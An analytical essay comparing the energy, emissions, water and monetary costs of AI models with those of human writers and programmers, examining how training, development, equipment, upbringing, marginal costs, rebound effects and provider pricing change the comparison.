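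Tomlinson and colleagues assumed that OpenAI retrained ChatGPT from scratch every month and that it answered 10 million queries a day. Spreading the 552 tonnes of CO2e from each training run over 300 million queries gives 1.84 grams per query, out of their total of 2.2 grams. If they had assumed yearly retraining, training would have added only 0.15 grams per query, and the ratio of human to AI emissions that their inputs give for a US writer would have risen from about 640 to 2,600. They report 0.10 grams per query for training BLOOM, although 50.5 tonnes spread over 300 million queries is 0.17 grams. This error hardly changes BLOOM's total, because running the model emits 1.47 grams per query.

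In the Codeforces study, Cheung and colleagues divided 50 GWh of training energy by 5.68 billion lifetime queries to get 8.8 Wh per query, four-fifths of the 11 Wh they assign to each one. If the training energy had been spread over ten times as many queries, programming with AI would have emitted about 9 times as much as programming by hand, instead of 33 times. Without training, the ratio would have been about 6.5.

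Ren and colleagues left training out. They argued that answering queries takes far more computation than training when a model is widely used, that nobody outside the developers knows how many queries it answers, and that doubling the model's footprint to cover equipment could also cover training's small share. But they doubled only the carbon and water figures, so their energy ratio of 44 excludes training.

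The table below spreads the same 50 GWh over different numbers of queries. The third column assumes running a query takes 0.24 Wh, Google's median for Gemini. The last column adds the training energy to the 19.5 Wh that Llama-3-70B uses for a page and compares the total with a US writer's household electricity.

| Lifetime queries | Training energy per query | Training's share of a 0.24 Wh query | Human-to-AI ratio for a page |
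|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50 Wh | 99.5% | 12 |
| 5.68 billion | 8.8 Wh | 97% | 30 |
| 100 billion | 0.5 Wh | 68% | 42 |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 Wh | 17% | 43 |

The lower rows are more realistic for the most popular chatbots. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's users at around one billion. If each sent ten queries a week to the same model for six months, the model would answer 260 billion queries, and training would add 0.19 Wh to each. Six months is a plausible working life for a leading model. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old.

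Another way to express the divisor is the number of queries at which running a model has emitted as much as training it. Morrison, Na and colleagues estimated this for small open models in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) by sending 2,400 real chat prompts to a single chip. For OLMo 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the break-even point was 1.05 billion queries when one request arrived each second, 7.7 billion at eight a second and 20.9 billion when all the requests arrived at once. Training emissions were the same in each case, but a busier chip uses less energy per answer, so it takes more answers to match them and training makes up a larger share of each query's footprint.

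### Experiments, failed runs and staff

Developers that publish a training footprint usually report only the final run, the one that produces the released model. Morrison, Na and colleagues also counted the 813 development runs behind their models, in which they tested settings, data mixtures and designs. Development used 459 MWh and the final runs 913 MWh, so development was a third of the total.

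A year later the proportions had reversed. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) found that developing Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, used about 12.3 GWh in total.

| Part of the Olmo 3 project | CO2e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 t | 15% |
| Development | 2,757 t | 65% |
| Generating training data | 675 t | 16% |
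| Making the equipment | 172 t | 4% |
| Total | 4,251 t | 100% |

The total is 6.6 times the figure for the final runs alone. It is more than eight times the earlier project's 493 tonnes, partly because the two studies counted power differently. The 2025 study counted only the power drawn by the graphics chips, while the 2026 study multiplied that power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server. Applying the same factor to the earlier project would reduce the increase to about fivefold.

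Development grew because training now has more stages, and each needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5 percent of the computing time for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and more than 91 percent for every later stage. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and learns from those that pass a check, is especially demanding. In the final runs, the later stages specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 17 times as much energy as those for its ordinary counterpart, and generating answers took 87 percent of that energy. The chips that update the model sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for answers.

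Failed runs account for little of the computing used in this development. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* reports that they took around a tenth of the computing in the development of Moshi, a speech model. Only 4 of the 1,472 failed runs used more than a year of one chip's time, presumably because most broke early. Ablation studies, which remove one part of a design to see what it contributes, took another tenth with only 80 runs.

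The pattern is similar at commercial developers. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing budget in 2024. The shares at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. If the 50 GWh in the Codeforces study covers only a final run, these shares imply 220 to 520 GWh for the full development. Spread over 100 billion queries, that would be 2.2 to 5.2 Wh each, or 9 to 22 times the energy used to run a median Gemini query. These figures are probably too high, because the shares measure spending rather than energy, and experiments leave rented chips idle more often than final runs do.

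It is not obvious that all of this cost should be assigned to the released model. Some experiments contribute to later models or to no model at all. Competitors also benefit. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them. An account of MiniMax's models could include a share of the cost of developing Claude, but there is no accepted rule for setting that share.

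One way to avoid the problem is to compare a company's total spending on development in a year with its total spending on answering queries. This includes the cost of every experiment and doesn't require guessing the number of queries. The figures for OpenAI and the other three companies come from Epoch AI.

| Company and period | Development computing | Computing for queries | Development per dollar of queries |
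|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.80 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.50 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $3.70 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $20 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from press reports of internal documents, which included projections. More recent evidence is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between development and queries. At Anthropic, the share for queries appears to have fallen from the 40 percent in the 2025 figures. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a computing bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with less than a third estimated to have gone on serving customers.

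These accounts weaken the case for ignoring training. Ren and colleagues may still be right about Llama, since other companies run it on their own equipment and Meta doesn't pay for it. The same is partly true of Z.ai, which publishes its models. OpenAI's figure also leaves out the queries that Microsoft answers with OpenAI's models. But for a company that mainly serves its own customers, development has recently cost at least as much as answering queries.

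If development used 2.8 units of energy for every unit used to run a model, as OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests, the ratio of human to AI energy use for a page would fall from 44 to about 12 for a US writer. For an Indian writer, it would fall from 3.4 to 0.9, so AI would use slightly more energy than the person.

That calculation overstates the development cost per query for a growing company, because this year's development produces next year's models. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies that it spent about $17 billion in 2025, including about $8 billion on queries. Dividing the $5 billion spent on development in 2024 by the $8 billion spent on queries in 2025 gives about 60 cents of development per dollar of queries, instead of $2.80. The ratios would then be about 27 for the US writer and 2.1 for the Indian one. This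 lower figure applies only while demand keeps growing that fast.

*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) finds that the impacts of training grew exponentially from 2013 to 2025, even though chips and methods became more efficient. Each new model therefore has to answer more queries than the last to keep the training impact per query from rising.

Staff are the remaining part of development, and their cost is too large to leave out. They cost MiniMax about a third as much as its development computing, and Z.ai about two-fifths, although some of these employees work in sales or administration. Their energy use, like the writer's, depends on what is counted. If 1,000 people work on a model for a year, they add about 1 GWh at 0.51 kWh an hour, the average US resident's household electricity use. At 28 kWh an hour, the preprint's figure for a full personal energy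 budget, they add 58 GWh, more than the 50 GWh used for training.

### Chips, spare capacity and water

Equipment is a small share of most published footprints, but the underlying data are poor. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, does not disclose the emissions from manufacturing them. Morrison, Na and colleagues borrowed a figure from an earlier study of BLOOM, which put the emissions at 3,700 kilograms of CO2e for a server with eight chips. Spread over a four-year life, that comes to 0.013 kilograms per chip per hour.

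Tomlinson and colleagues assumed manufacturing emissions of 150 kilograms per chip and a chip life of only 1.5 years. They put the manufacture of the chips that trained GPT-3 at 0.0001 grams per query, but this figure appears to have the wrong units. Training used 1,287 MWh, which would take 3.2 million hours on a single 400-watt chip, or the full working lives of about 245 chips. Making 245 chips emits 37 tonnes, which is 0.12 grams for each of the 300 million queries. That equals 0.00012 kilograms, so the published figure matches if it is read as kilograms. Correcting it raises the equipment's share of ChatGPT's footprint from about 1 percent to 6 percent, which doesn't change their main conclusion.

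| Footprint | Equipment's share of CO2e |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, as published | 1% |
| ChatGPT, with the units corrected | 6% |
| OLMo models, 2025 study | 4% |
| Olmo 3, 2026 study | 4% |
| Olmo 3, if chips last 1.5 years | 10% |
| Olmo 3, if chips last 1.5 years and stand unused half the time | 18% |

The last two rows recalculate the 2026 figures with different assumptions, which bring the equipment's share into the range of 10 to 30 percent that Ren and colleagues cite for servers. Repairs have a smaller effect. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and needed replacing, the share for Olmo 3 would rise from 4 percent to between 5 and 6 percent over four years.

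The equipment's share also depends on the electricity supply. The Olmo 3 data centre's supply emits 332 grams per kWh, while Google's figures for Gemini imply 125 grams. At 125 grams, running the chips would emit over 60 percent less, and the equipment's share would reach 10 percent without any change in how the chips are made or used.

Spare capacity uses electricity as well as equipment. A provider must have enough servers for the busiest hour, plus some in reserve. To cover this, Garland and Heneghan add 31 percent to the energy of each request by multiplying three allowances: 8 percent for uneven demand over the day, 10 percent for the network that connects the servers, and 10 percent for backup capacity. The network allowance draws on Nvidia's specifications, while the other two are illustrative. They assume cooling and other building overhead add another 5 to 40 percent. A new service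 with few customers could easily have far more idle equipment than they allow for.

Water use depends more on location than on the model. Training OLMo 2's 13-billion-parameter model in Iowa took 46 percent more electricity than training the 7-billion-parameter one in Texas, but 4.4 times as much water. These figures include no water for cooling the hardware, because the researchers assumed closed-loop systems that evaporate none. Most of the difference comes from the power stations, which consume an estimated 3.1 litres per kWh for the Iowa site and 1.29 for the Texas one. Making the chips adds very little on the available estimates, with 40,000 of the nearly 16 million litres for Olmo 3. Spread over 100 billion queries, that project's total would come to 0.16 millilitres per query.

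### Twenty years of growing up

The energy used to raise a person can be spread over their working hours in the same way. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 17 MWh of food energy in 20 years. Over a career of 80,000 hours (40 years at 2,000 hours a year), that is about 0.2 kWh per hour of work. If we count all the energy a US resident uses, at 88,200 kWh a year, the 20-year total is about 1.8 GWh, or 22 kWh per hour of work. The table also shows two boundaries between these, one of them based on Carlos Baquero's estimate of the electricity needed to raise a 20-year-old in the United States.

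| What counts for the first 20 years | Total | Per hour of work | Per 500-word page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food eaten | 17 MWh | 0.2 kWh | 0.35 kWh |
| US household electricity | 89 MWh | 1.1 kWh | 1.9 kWh |
| All US electricity | 250 MWh | 3.1 kWh | 5.2 kWh |
| All US primary energy | 1,760 MWh | 22 kWh | 37 kWh |

The food alone comes to 0.35 kWh a page, seven times the 0.05 kWh that training adds to each query when a 50 GWh run serves only a billion queries. By this arithmetic, leaving training out on both sides, as Ren and colleagues did, favours the person. Counting household electricity in childhood as well as in adulthood would raise the writer's total from 0.85 to 2.7 kWh a page.

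The number of hours to divide a childhood's energy by is as debatable as the number of queries. People also use what they learn as children outside work, in friendships and in raising their own children. Spreading the same energy over all the hours of the 60 years after childhood would reduce the food figure from 0.2 to 0.03 kWh an hour and the full figure from 22 to 3.4. An account like Dornfeld's, which divides a country's energy among its workers, already includes upbringing, so adding a childhood to it would count that energy twice.

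Schooling is closer to model training than childhood as a whole is, since people undertake at least some of it to prepare for a job. A four-year degree at full US energy use per person accounts for 353 MWh, or 4.4 kWh per hour of a career. But the student would have used most of that energy anyway, for heating, travel and food. Only the energy for lecture halls, laboratories and extra journeys resembles the electricity a company buys to train a model. Someone who objects to counting the energy used over a whole childhood could still count this part.

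### Why copying changes the arithmetic

A trained model is a file that a company can copy to as many servers as it has. Each copy needs chips and electricity to run, but none needs training again, so doubling the number of pages the model writes halves the training energy per page. A teacher can pass on knowledge to hundreds of students, and a textbook can reach millions, but every student must still spend years learning it, so doubling the number of human writers means raising and educating twice as many people.

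At 1.67 hours a page, a person writing full-time for a whole career would produce about 48,000 pages, so the energy used in their upbringing can be spread over at most that many. This comes to 0.35 kWh per page if only food is counted. For a model that took 50 GWh to train, training energy per page falls below that figure after about 140 million pages. If the upbringing instead includes a per-person share of all US energy use, and the model's electricity is converted to fuel at 40 percent efficiency, the threshold is about 3.4 million pages. Counting all the energy used in development could raise these thresholds tenfold, to 1.4 billion and 34 million pages. If each query produced a page, a service with a billion users each sending ten queries a week would pass even the highest threshold in about a day.

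The advantage disappears for models that few people use. The final post-training of the ordinary 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 took 5,659 kWh. If a firm used the same amount of energy to adapt a model to its own documents, and then used the model to write 10,000 pages, the adaptation alone would add 0.57 kWh per page. That is about 29 times what Llama-3-70B uses to write a page, and it would reduce the ratio of a US writer's household electricity to the AI's from 44 to about 1.4. Over a million pages, the adaptation would add less than 0.006 kWh per page. If the firm also ran its own experiments, in the same proportion as in Olmo 3's later training stages, it would use more than ten times as much energy, and at 10,000 pages the AI would need several times the writer's household electricity.

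People also stay useful for longer than models. A company that replaces its model every six months trains 80 models during one 40-year career, while a writer is raised once and keeps learning on the job. At 50 GWh each, the 80 models would use 4,000 GWh of electricity, as much as raising 16,000 Americans by Baquero's estimate. That is a lot of energy if the models serve one office, but very little per user if they serve a billion people. How to divide this energy among tasks is a separate question from whether a company should still count it after using it.

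Sam Altman's argument also counted the hundred billion people who have ever lived. Including evolution and past culture doesn't help compare a model with a writer, because both depend on them. Language models learn from text that people wrote, on chips that people designed, so any energy counted towards the writer for human history should be counted towards the model as well. Adding the same amount to both sides leaves the difference between them unchanged, but a large enough amount would push their ratio towards 1, whatever the model or the writer used.

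There is also no sensible way to decide how much of the cost of inventing writing to assign to each task. Amortising that cost means dividing it by a number of tasks, but writing has contributed to every document since its invention and will contribute to those not yet written. An author could divide by a billion pages or a trillion, and no measurement would show which was right. A model's lifetime queries at least have a true number, which the developer could publish.

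## Average cost and the cost of one more task

A ratio of averages doesn't show how resource use changes when a firm moves a task from a person to a machine, because most of the resources in both averages are used either way.

Suppose a firm uses Llama-3-70B instead of paying a writer to produce 1,000 pages. The writer would have spent about 1,670 hours on them, or nearly ten months of full-time work. With Ren and colleagues' figures, the average method assigns about 850 kWh of household electricity to the writer's pages and 19.5 kWh of electricity to the model's, so the switch appears to save about 830 kWh.

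But the writer's home still uses electricity when AI does the task. The only certain change is the 19.5 kWh that the data centre adds. If the writer's laptop now stays off, that saves 7 kWh if it draws 4 watts or 125 kWh if it draws 75 watts, so total energy use either rises by about 13 kWh or falls by about 105 kWh. If concentrated thinking takes 1 watt, stopping it saves less than 2 kWh.

Office energy adds to the possible saving, but leaving one desk empty saves much less than that desk's share of the office's energy use. In *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that heating, lighting and shared equipment run at roughly fixed rates while a building is open. They attribute about 15 percent of commercial building energy to computing, office equipment, and heating, cooling and lighting for occupants. Suppose the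 writer's share of the office's power use averages 200 watts during working hours, or about 330 kWh for the whole job. Leaving the desk empty might save 50 kWh if the office stays open, and the firm would have to give up the space to save all 330.

Commuting can use more energy than everything else. Suppose the writer drives 20 miles a day in a car that gets 25 miles per gallon. A gallon of petrol holds about 34 kWh, so over 208 working days the drive uses about 5,600 kWh of fuel.

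| What changes when the model writes the 1,000 pages | Net change in energy use |
|---|---|
| Only the model's electricity | +19.5 kWh |
| A 4-watt laptop also stays off | +13 kWh |
| A 75-watt laptop stays off instead | −105 kWh |
| The 75-watt laptop stays off and the firm gives up the office space | −440 kWh |
| The writer also stops commuting | −6,100 kWh, mostly petrol |

The last figure is about seven times the saving calculated from averages, so averages can understate the effect of a decision as well as overstate it. But that saving doesn't occur if the writer takes another job with the same commute or always worked at home.

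A ten-minute human check of every page lowered the average ratio from 44 to about 8, but only because the average counts household electricity that the reviewer would use anyway. The 167 hours of checking add only the electricity the laptop draws, between 0.7 and 12.5 kWh.

### What each decision can still change

Training is a sunk cost for a firm deciding whether to send one more query, because no present decision can recover it. The energy used to run that query can also be well below the average, because a server that is already on needs little extra power to do more work. On the server that Luo and colleagues metered, raising the load from one request a second to sixteen used about 0.17 joules per extra token, compared with an average of 0.92 at the higher rate. If the same proportion held for Llama-3-70B, 1,000 extra pages on lightly loaded servers would add less than 4 kWh, and switching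 off even the 4-watt laptop would save more than that.

That holds only while the servers have spare capacity. When demand stays high, the provider orders more chips and builds another data centre, so the cost of additional pages includes making the equipment, housing it and keeping some of it in reserve.

Before a developer commits to building its next model, the training is not yet a sunk cost, and the developer expects future customers to pay for it. Suppose expected demand of 100 billion queries justifies a 50 GWh training run. If developers adjust training in proportion to expected demand, and each page takes one query, 1,000 pages account for 0.5 kWh of it. An order that small will almost certainly not change the training run, but a tiny chance of causing a very large change can have the same expected effect. The assumption that training is proportional to demand is a guess, however.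 A developer competing with a rival may train the model regardless of demand, while rapid growth may encourage it to train several.

The worker's costs become adjustable in a similar way:

| Decision | What can change for the AI | What can change for the worker |
|---|---|---|
| The next query | Electricity on servers already running | The laptop |
| The next data centre or office lease | Chips, cooling, buildings and power supply | Office space and commuting |
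| The next model or generation of staff | Training and experiments | Recruitment, professional education, where people live |

Comparisons go wrong when they use average cost for one side and the cost of one more task for the other. Ren and colleagues leave out the AI's training but include a household in the writer's total, while Cheung and colleagues include the AI's training but count only a laptop for the programmer. In each study, the mismatch favours the side that comes out ahead. Counting only what one more task adds on both sides would cut the AI's emissions in the programming study from 33 times the person's to about 6.5 times. It would also cut the human-to-AI energy ratio for writing a page from 44 to either 6.4 or 0.35, depending on the laptop.

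### Emissions from one more kilowatt-hour

Power grids have average and marginal emissions too. At the US average of 390 grams of CO2e per kWh, running the model on 1,000 pages accounts for 7.6 kilograms. But *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) explains that extra demand falls on the marginal generating unit, the one a grid operator turns up to balance supply in that hour. Running the model therefore adds 19.5 kilograms if that unit burns coal and emits 1,000 grams per kWh, but almost nothing if the operator would otherwise have turned down a wind farm.

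The same method applies to the laptop. If it and the data centre draw on the same grid in the same hours, their emission rates are equal and the comparison depends only on kilowatt-hours. Otherwise, the option that uses less energy can produce more emissions. For example, leaving a 75-watt laptop off saves 12.5 kilograms of emissions on a grid where extra power emits 100 grams per kWh, less than the 19.5 kilograms the data centre adds in the coal example.

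For the same reason, moving computing to a region with cleaner electricity doesn't always reduce emissions. The region may still burn gas or coal to meet additional demand. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025) cites research in which shifting data-centre load left emissions nearly unchanged or raised them. It recommends estimating how a change in load at each location affects emissions across the whole grid.

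Over several years, demand also affects which power stations exist. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* distinguishes the average rate from a long-run marginal rate, which measures emissions from the power stations that companies build or avoid building when demand changes permanently. Most academic studies use the average rate because it is easy to obtain and fits the GHG Protocol, the main standard for corporate emissions accounts. The long-run rate is better suited to data centre growth because data centre owners and utilities are deciding now what to build. But it is harder to estimate because it depends on what would have been built otherwise.

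Growing demand can delay the closure of old power stations as well as prompt new ones. Some new data centres don't use the grid's mix at all. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a trend towards generating power on site, because grids are congested and connections take years. If an on-site plant burns gas, its emissions don't fall when the grid's average does. The study cites a projection that electricity demand from AI data centres will more than quadruple between 2024 and 2030, so over three-quarters of the 2030 demand would be new. An average for the existing grid is a weak guide to the emissions from supplying that new demand.

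### More pages, free hours and spare money

The worked example assumes that the firm still wants 1,000 pages. A rebound effect occurs when a cheaper or faster service leads people to consume more of that service or of something else. Ren and colleagues expect a rebound effect from AI writing and call a straightforward replacement of people "improbable". They expect more content and new work for editors, curators and technicians, whose offices and commutes will also use resources.

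By the average method, the firm could order 44 AI pages for every human page before using up the energy saving. If the firm really saves only the energy used by a 75-watt laptop, it could order about six. At Ren and colleagues' AI price of $0.08 a page, the $12,080 that the writer would have earned for 1,000 pages would buy about 151,000 AI pages, or 151 for every human page. Producing them would take about 2,900 kWh. Few firms have a use for that much text, but many might want several versions of each page.

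Koomey and Masanet argue that demand for AI is rising quickly because the technology is new and spreading, not because it has become more efficient. Only the pages that people order because of the lower cost or greater speed count as rebound.

The writer also has 1,670 hours free for other activities. Reading at home would add little to energy use, but an hour of driving the same car at 30 miles an hour uses about 40 kWh of petrol, twice what the model uses for all 1,000 pages.

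The largest effect on energy use may come from spending the money saved. The United States used 96.3 quadrillion British thermal units of primary energy in 2025, or about 28,200 terawatt-hours (TWh), according to the Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) puts the year's output at $30.8 trillion. That is an average of 0.92 kWh per dollar, so spending the $12 saved on one page in the ordinary way uses about 11 kWh. The model uses 0.02 kWh of electricity to write the page, or about 0.05 kWh of primary energy, so spending the saving takes more than 200 times as much energy as writing the page.

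Eleven kilowatt-hours is an average, and extra output seems to take less energy. Between 2022 and 2025, US output after inflation grew by about 8 percent while primary energy use grew by 1.4 percent. Dividing the added energy by the added output gives about 0.17 kWh per additional dollar, or 2 kWh for $12. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the efficiency gains in those years would have happened without the growth. Even 2 kWh is about 40 times the fuel used to produce the page.

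When the firm keeps $12, the writer loses $12, so at first spending only moves from the writer to the firm, and total energy use depends on what each of them buys. The economy grows by the full $12 only if the writer finds other work of the same value. That outcome is the best one for the writer, and also the one in which energy use is most likely to rise.

### Two estimates for whole economies

Two studies from 2026 try to add up such effects, one for energy use in the United States and one for global emissions.

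He and colleagues start with the share of tasks in each occupation that AI could automate or assist, then assign each occupation to commercial buildings, industry or commercial transport. Multiplying a sector's energy use by its workers' average exposure gives the energy that AI might affect. The change in that energy is:

change = adoption × exposed energy × [(1 − efficiency gain) × (1 + growth in activity) − 1] + energy for new services

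If AI cuts the energy needed for each unit of output by 20 percent, total energy use rises once output grows by more than 25 percent. He and colleagues drew the efficiency gains and growth rates 10,000 times from ranges based on earlier research. They assumed full adoption, set energy for new services to zero and left out the data centres. The table converts their results to TWh.

| Sector | Exposed energy | Median change | Range covering 90% of draws |
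|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 1,230 TWh | −64 TWh | −147 to +23 |
| Industry | 1,320 TWh | +366 TWh | +144 to +642 |
| Commercial transport | 1,000 TWh | +328 TWh | +117 to +592 |
| Total | 3,550 TWh | +633 TWh | +152 to +1,207 |

The median total is more than three times the 176 TWh that all US data centres used in 2023. Most writing takes place in commercial buildings, where the net saving is about 5 percent of the exposed energy. The average method implies that moving a page to AI cuts its energy by 98 percent. Even 5 percent may be too high. When He and colleagues weight office jobs by how directly they affect energy use, the exposed energy in commercial buildings falls by about 70 percent, which would reduce the saving to around 19 TWh. AI's own electricity use could easily exceed that.

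The signs depend heavily on the multiplier assumed for how strongly each sector's demand responds to lower costs. Energy use rises once the multiplier passes about 0.8. He and colleagues allow values of 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings and 1.5 to 2.5 for industry and transport, so the chosen ranges largely determine whether energy use rises or falls in each sector. Their evidence comes from older technologies, including ride-hailing, because nobody has yet measured rebound from AI in these sectors. Rebound studies also usually report the share of an energy saving that extra activity cancels, while this model requires the growth in activity itself. A strict conversion halves the total, to about 316 TWh.

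Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, add an AI sector to DICE-2023, a widely used long-term model in which economic growth causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces output. They calculate emissions by multiplying the stocks of AI equipment and all other capital each by its own carbon intensity, then subtracting a percentage for emissions that AI helps other industries avoid. They model one case in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and another in which its effect resembles that of an industrial revolution.

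| | DICE without the AI boom | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in output per person, 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100, billion tonnes of CO2 | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Added by computing | | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Added by economic growth | | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Avoided through AI applications (implied) | | 8.3 | 12.3 |
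| Extra warming by 2100 | | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |

These results assume weak climate policy, with a global carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5 percent a year, reaching only about $43 by 2100. Ye and colleagues also assume that AI applications avoid 3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2035 at no extra cost, a figure midway between two published estimates. For AI to cause no net increase in emissions, its applications would have to lower the carbon intensity of the world economy by about 28 percent in the slower case and 90 percent in the faster one.

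Policy affects the climate costs of AI more than the energy used per task does. With weak policy, these costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the slower case and a quarter in the faster one. With the model's optimal carbon tax, they cancel less than 4 percent in either case.

Both studies find that the wider effects of AI raise the total, but the researchers disagree about the cause. He and colleagues conclude that using AI in factories and freight increases energy use, because cheaper production leads to more of it. Ye and colleagues treat AI's applications as lowering the total and attribute the increase to computing and general growth. He and colleagues consider computing the smaller part of AI's footprint, but in Ye and colleagues' faster case it adds almost twice as much as economic growth. Some of the disagreement comes from the studies' different scopes, since one applies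 full adoption to today's US economy and the other covers the world over decades of investment. The computing estimate also starts from an uncertain figure. Ye and colleagues set the AI sector's initial emissions at 220 million tonnes, while published estimates for data centres around 2020 range from 38 to 330 million.

Koomey and Masanet doubt that current economic models represent technology in enough detail for this kind of work. They recommend measuring energy use and economic activity before and after an organisation adopts AI. The firm in the worked example could compare its electricity bills, office space, travel and number of pages ordered for the year before the change and the year after. This would show most of the direct effects and some of the rebound, but it would not show what the writer did next.

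### When an average is the right measure

The best argument for averages is that marginal costs can leave most of a shared total unassigned. Suppose an office has 50 writers, each with the 330 kWh share from the worked example, so the building uses 16,500 kWh. If one writer leaves, the office saves about 50 kWh. Assigning that amount to every writer accounts for only 2,500 kWh, whereas the average shares add up to the total. Averages therefore suit an account of responsibility, which does not predict what will happen if someone leaves. Stefan Pauliuk, in his post for the International Society for Industrial Ecology, accepts on these grounds that rebound lies outside a simple attributional study, though he rejects the shares that Tomlinson and colleagues assigned.

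Averages can also approximate what happens over decades. If 50 writers leave one by one, the firm eventually gives up the floor and saves the full 330 kWh per writer. With enough time, cities build fewer offices and people move closer to other work. Even the population can adjust, through migration or family size.

This works better for offices than for homes. A writer who retrains as a nurse still uses a refrigerator at home, and the average method only reassigns its electricity from writing to nursing. If the writer finds no work and the household uses less, the saving comes from lost income. Population might change over generations, but there is little reason to expect it to fall because software does more writing.

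Over a long enough period, the AI's fixed costs also become adjustable. Anyone who defends averages on this ground therefore has to include the development of new models, which could lower the ratio for a US writer's page from 44 to as little as 12.

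## The price of AI work against wages

Employers usually compare AI with staff in dollars, because that is how they pay for both. Unlike an energy figure, the price of AI also covers chips, buildings, engineers' salaries, the provider's profit, and any premium that customers will pay when computing is scarce. These make up nearly all of the price. In the *Joules-to-GDP* tests, GLM 5.2 cost $1.92 per task and used about 0.17 kWh, including overhead. At 10 cents per kWh, the electricity would cost less than 2 cents, or under 1 percent of the total.

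*Joules-to-GDP* still recommends joules over dollars, because providers can change their prices. Anthropic did so in 2026 to handle a spike in demand, according to Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026). The same task on the same chips can therefore cost a customer more from one month to the next. Dollars are useful for deciding what to buy now, but joules are better for tracking efficiency over several years.

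### Price, serving cost and subsidy

A provider's marginal cost for a task is mostly electricity and chip time, while its average cost also includes training, experiments and salaries. The price can differ from both. If the price is below marginal cost, the provider loses money on every request. If it is above marginal cost but below average cost, customers pay for the service they use and investors pay for part of the development.

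Anthropic's accounts, published for its stock market listing, suggest that investors paid for much of the development in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports revenue of $4.6 billion that year, and *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Anthropic therefore spent at least $2.70 for every dollar it received from customers.

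Each dollar Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure brought in about 40 cents of revenue in early 2025 and $2.08 by the June quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of 8 percent, even after paying to train new models. Sacra, which researches companies for investors, reports that revenue per dollar fell to $1.72 in the next quarter, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. The operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion. The net loss was $104 billion, but most of it came from a change in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar financing, so it is not evidence that Anthropic underpriced its service.

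Estimates of Anthropic's cost of serving customers vary widely. Before its accounts became public, PitchBook (2026) put its gross margin at about 44 percent, which implies a serving cost of 56 cents per dollar of revenue. According to the accounts, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Downing estimated that less than a third of this went on serving customers. Revenue was $16.3 billion, so the computing used to serve customers cost under 20 cents per dollar of revenue, though serving them also involves other costs. On either estimate, the average customer paid more than the marginal cost.

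An average can hide subsidies to particular customers, such as someone on a flat monthly subscription who runs agents all day. Anthropic's figures also don't show whether OpenAI was subsidising its prices in 2024, as Ren and colleagues suspected. If OpenAI had needed to charge 2.7 times as much to cover its spending, the researchers' human-to-AI cost ratio for a page would fall from 150 to about 55.

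### Does an hour of AI work get more expensive?

Much of the debate about future costs relies on tests by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR uses them to estimate a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the time human experts need for tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

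Time horizons have grown exponentially, but so has the computing that agents use. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord asked which was growing faster. He divided the cost of a task at a model's time horizon by the length of that horizon to get an hourly-equivalent cost, which can be compared with an engineer's pay.

Ord took the costs from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows as its budget increases. Both axes are logarithmic, so every point on a diagonal line has the same hourly cost. A model's hourly cost is lowest where one of these lines just touches its curve, a point Ord calls the sweet spot. Beyond it, each extra dollar adds less to the time horizon. He placed the saturation point where a 10 percent larger budget extends the time horizon by only 1 percent.

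| Model | Point on its curve | Hourly-equivalent cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
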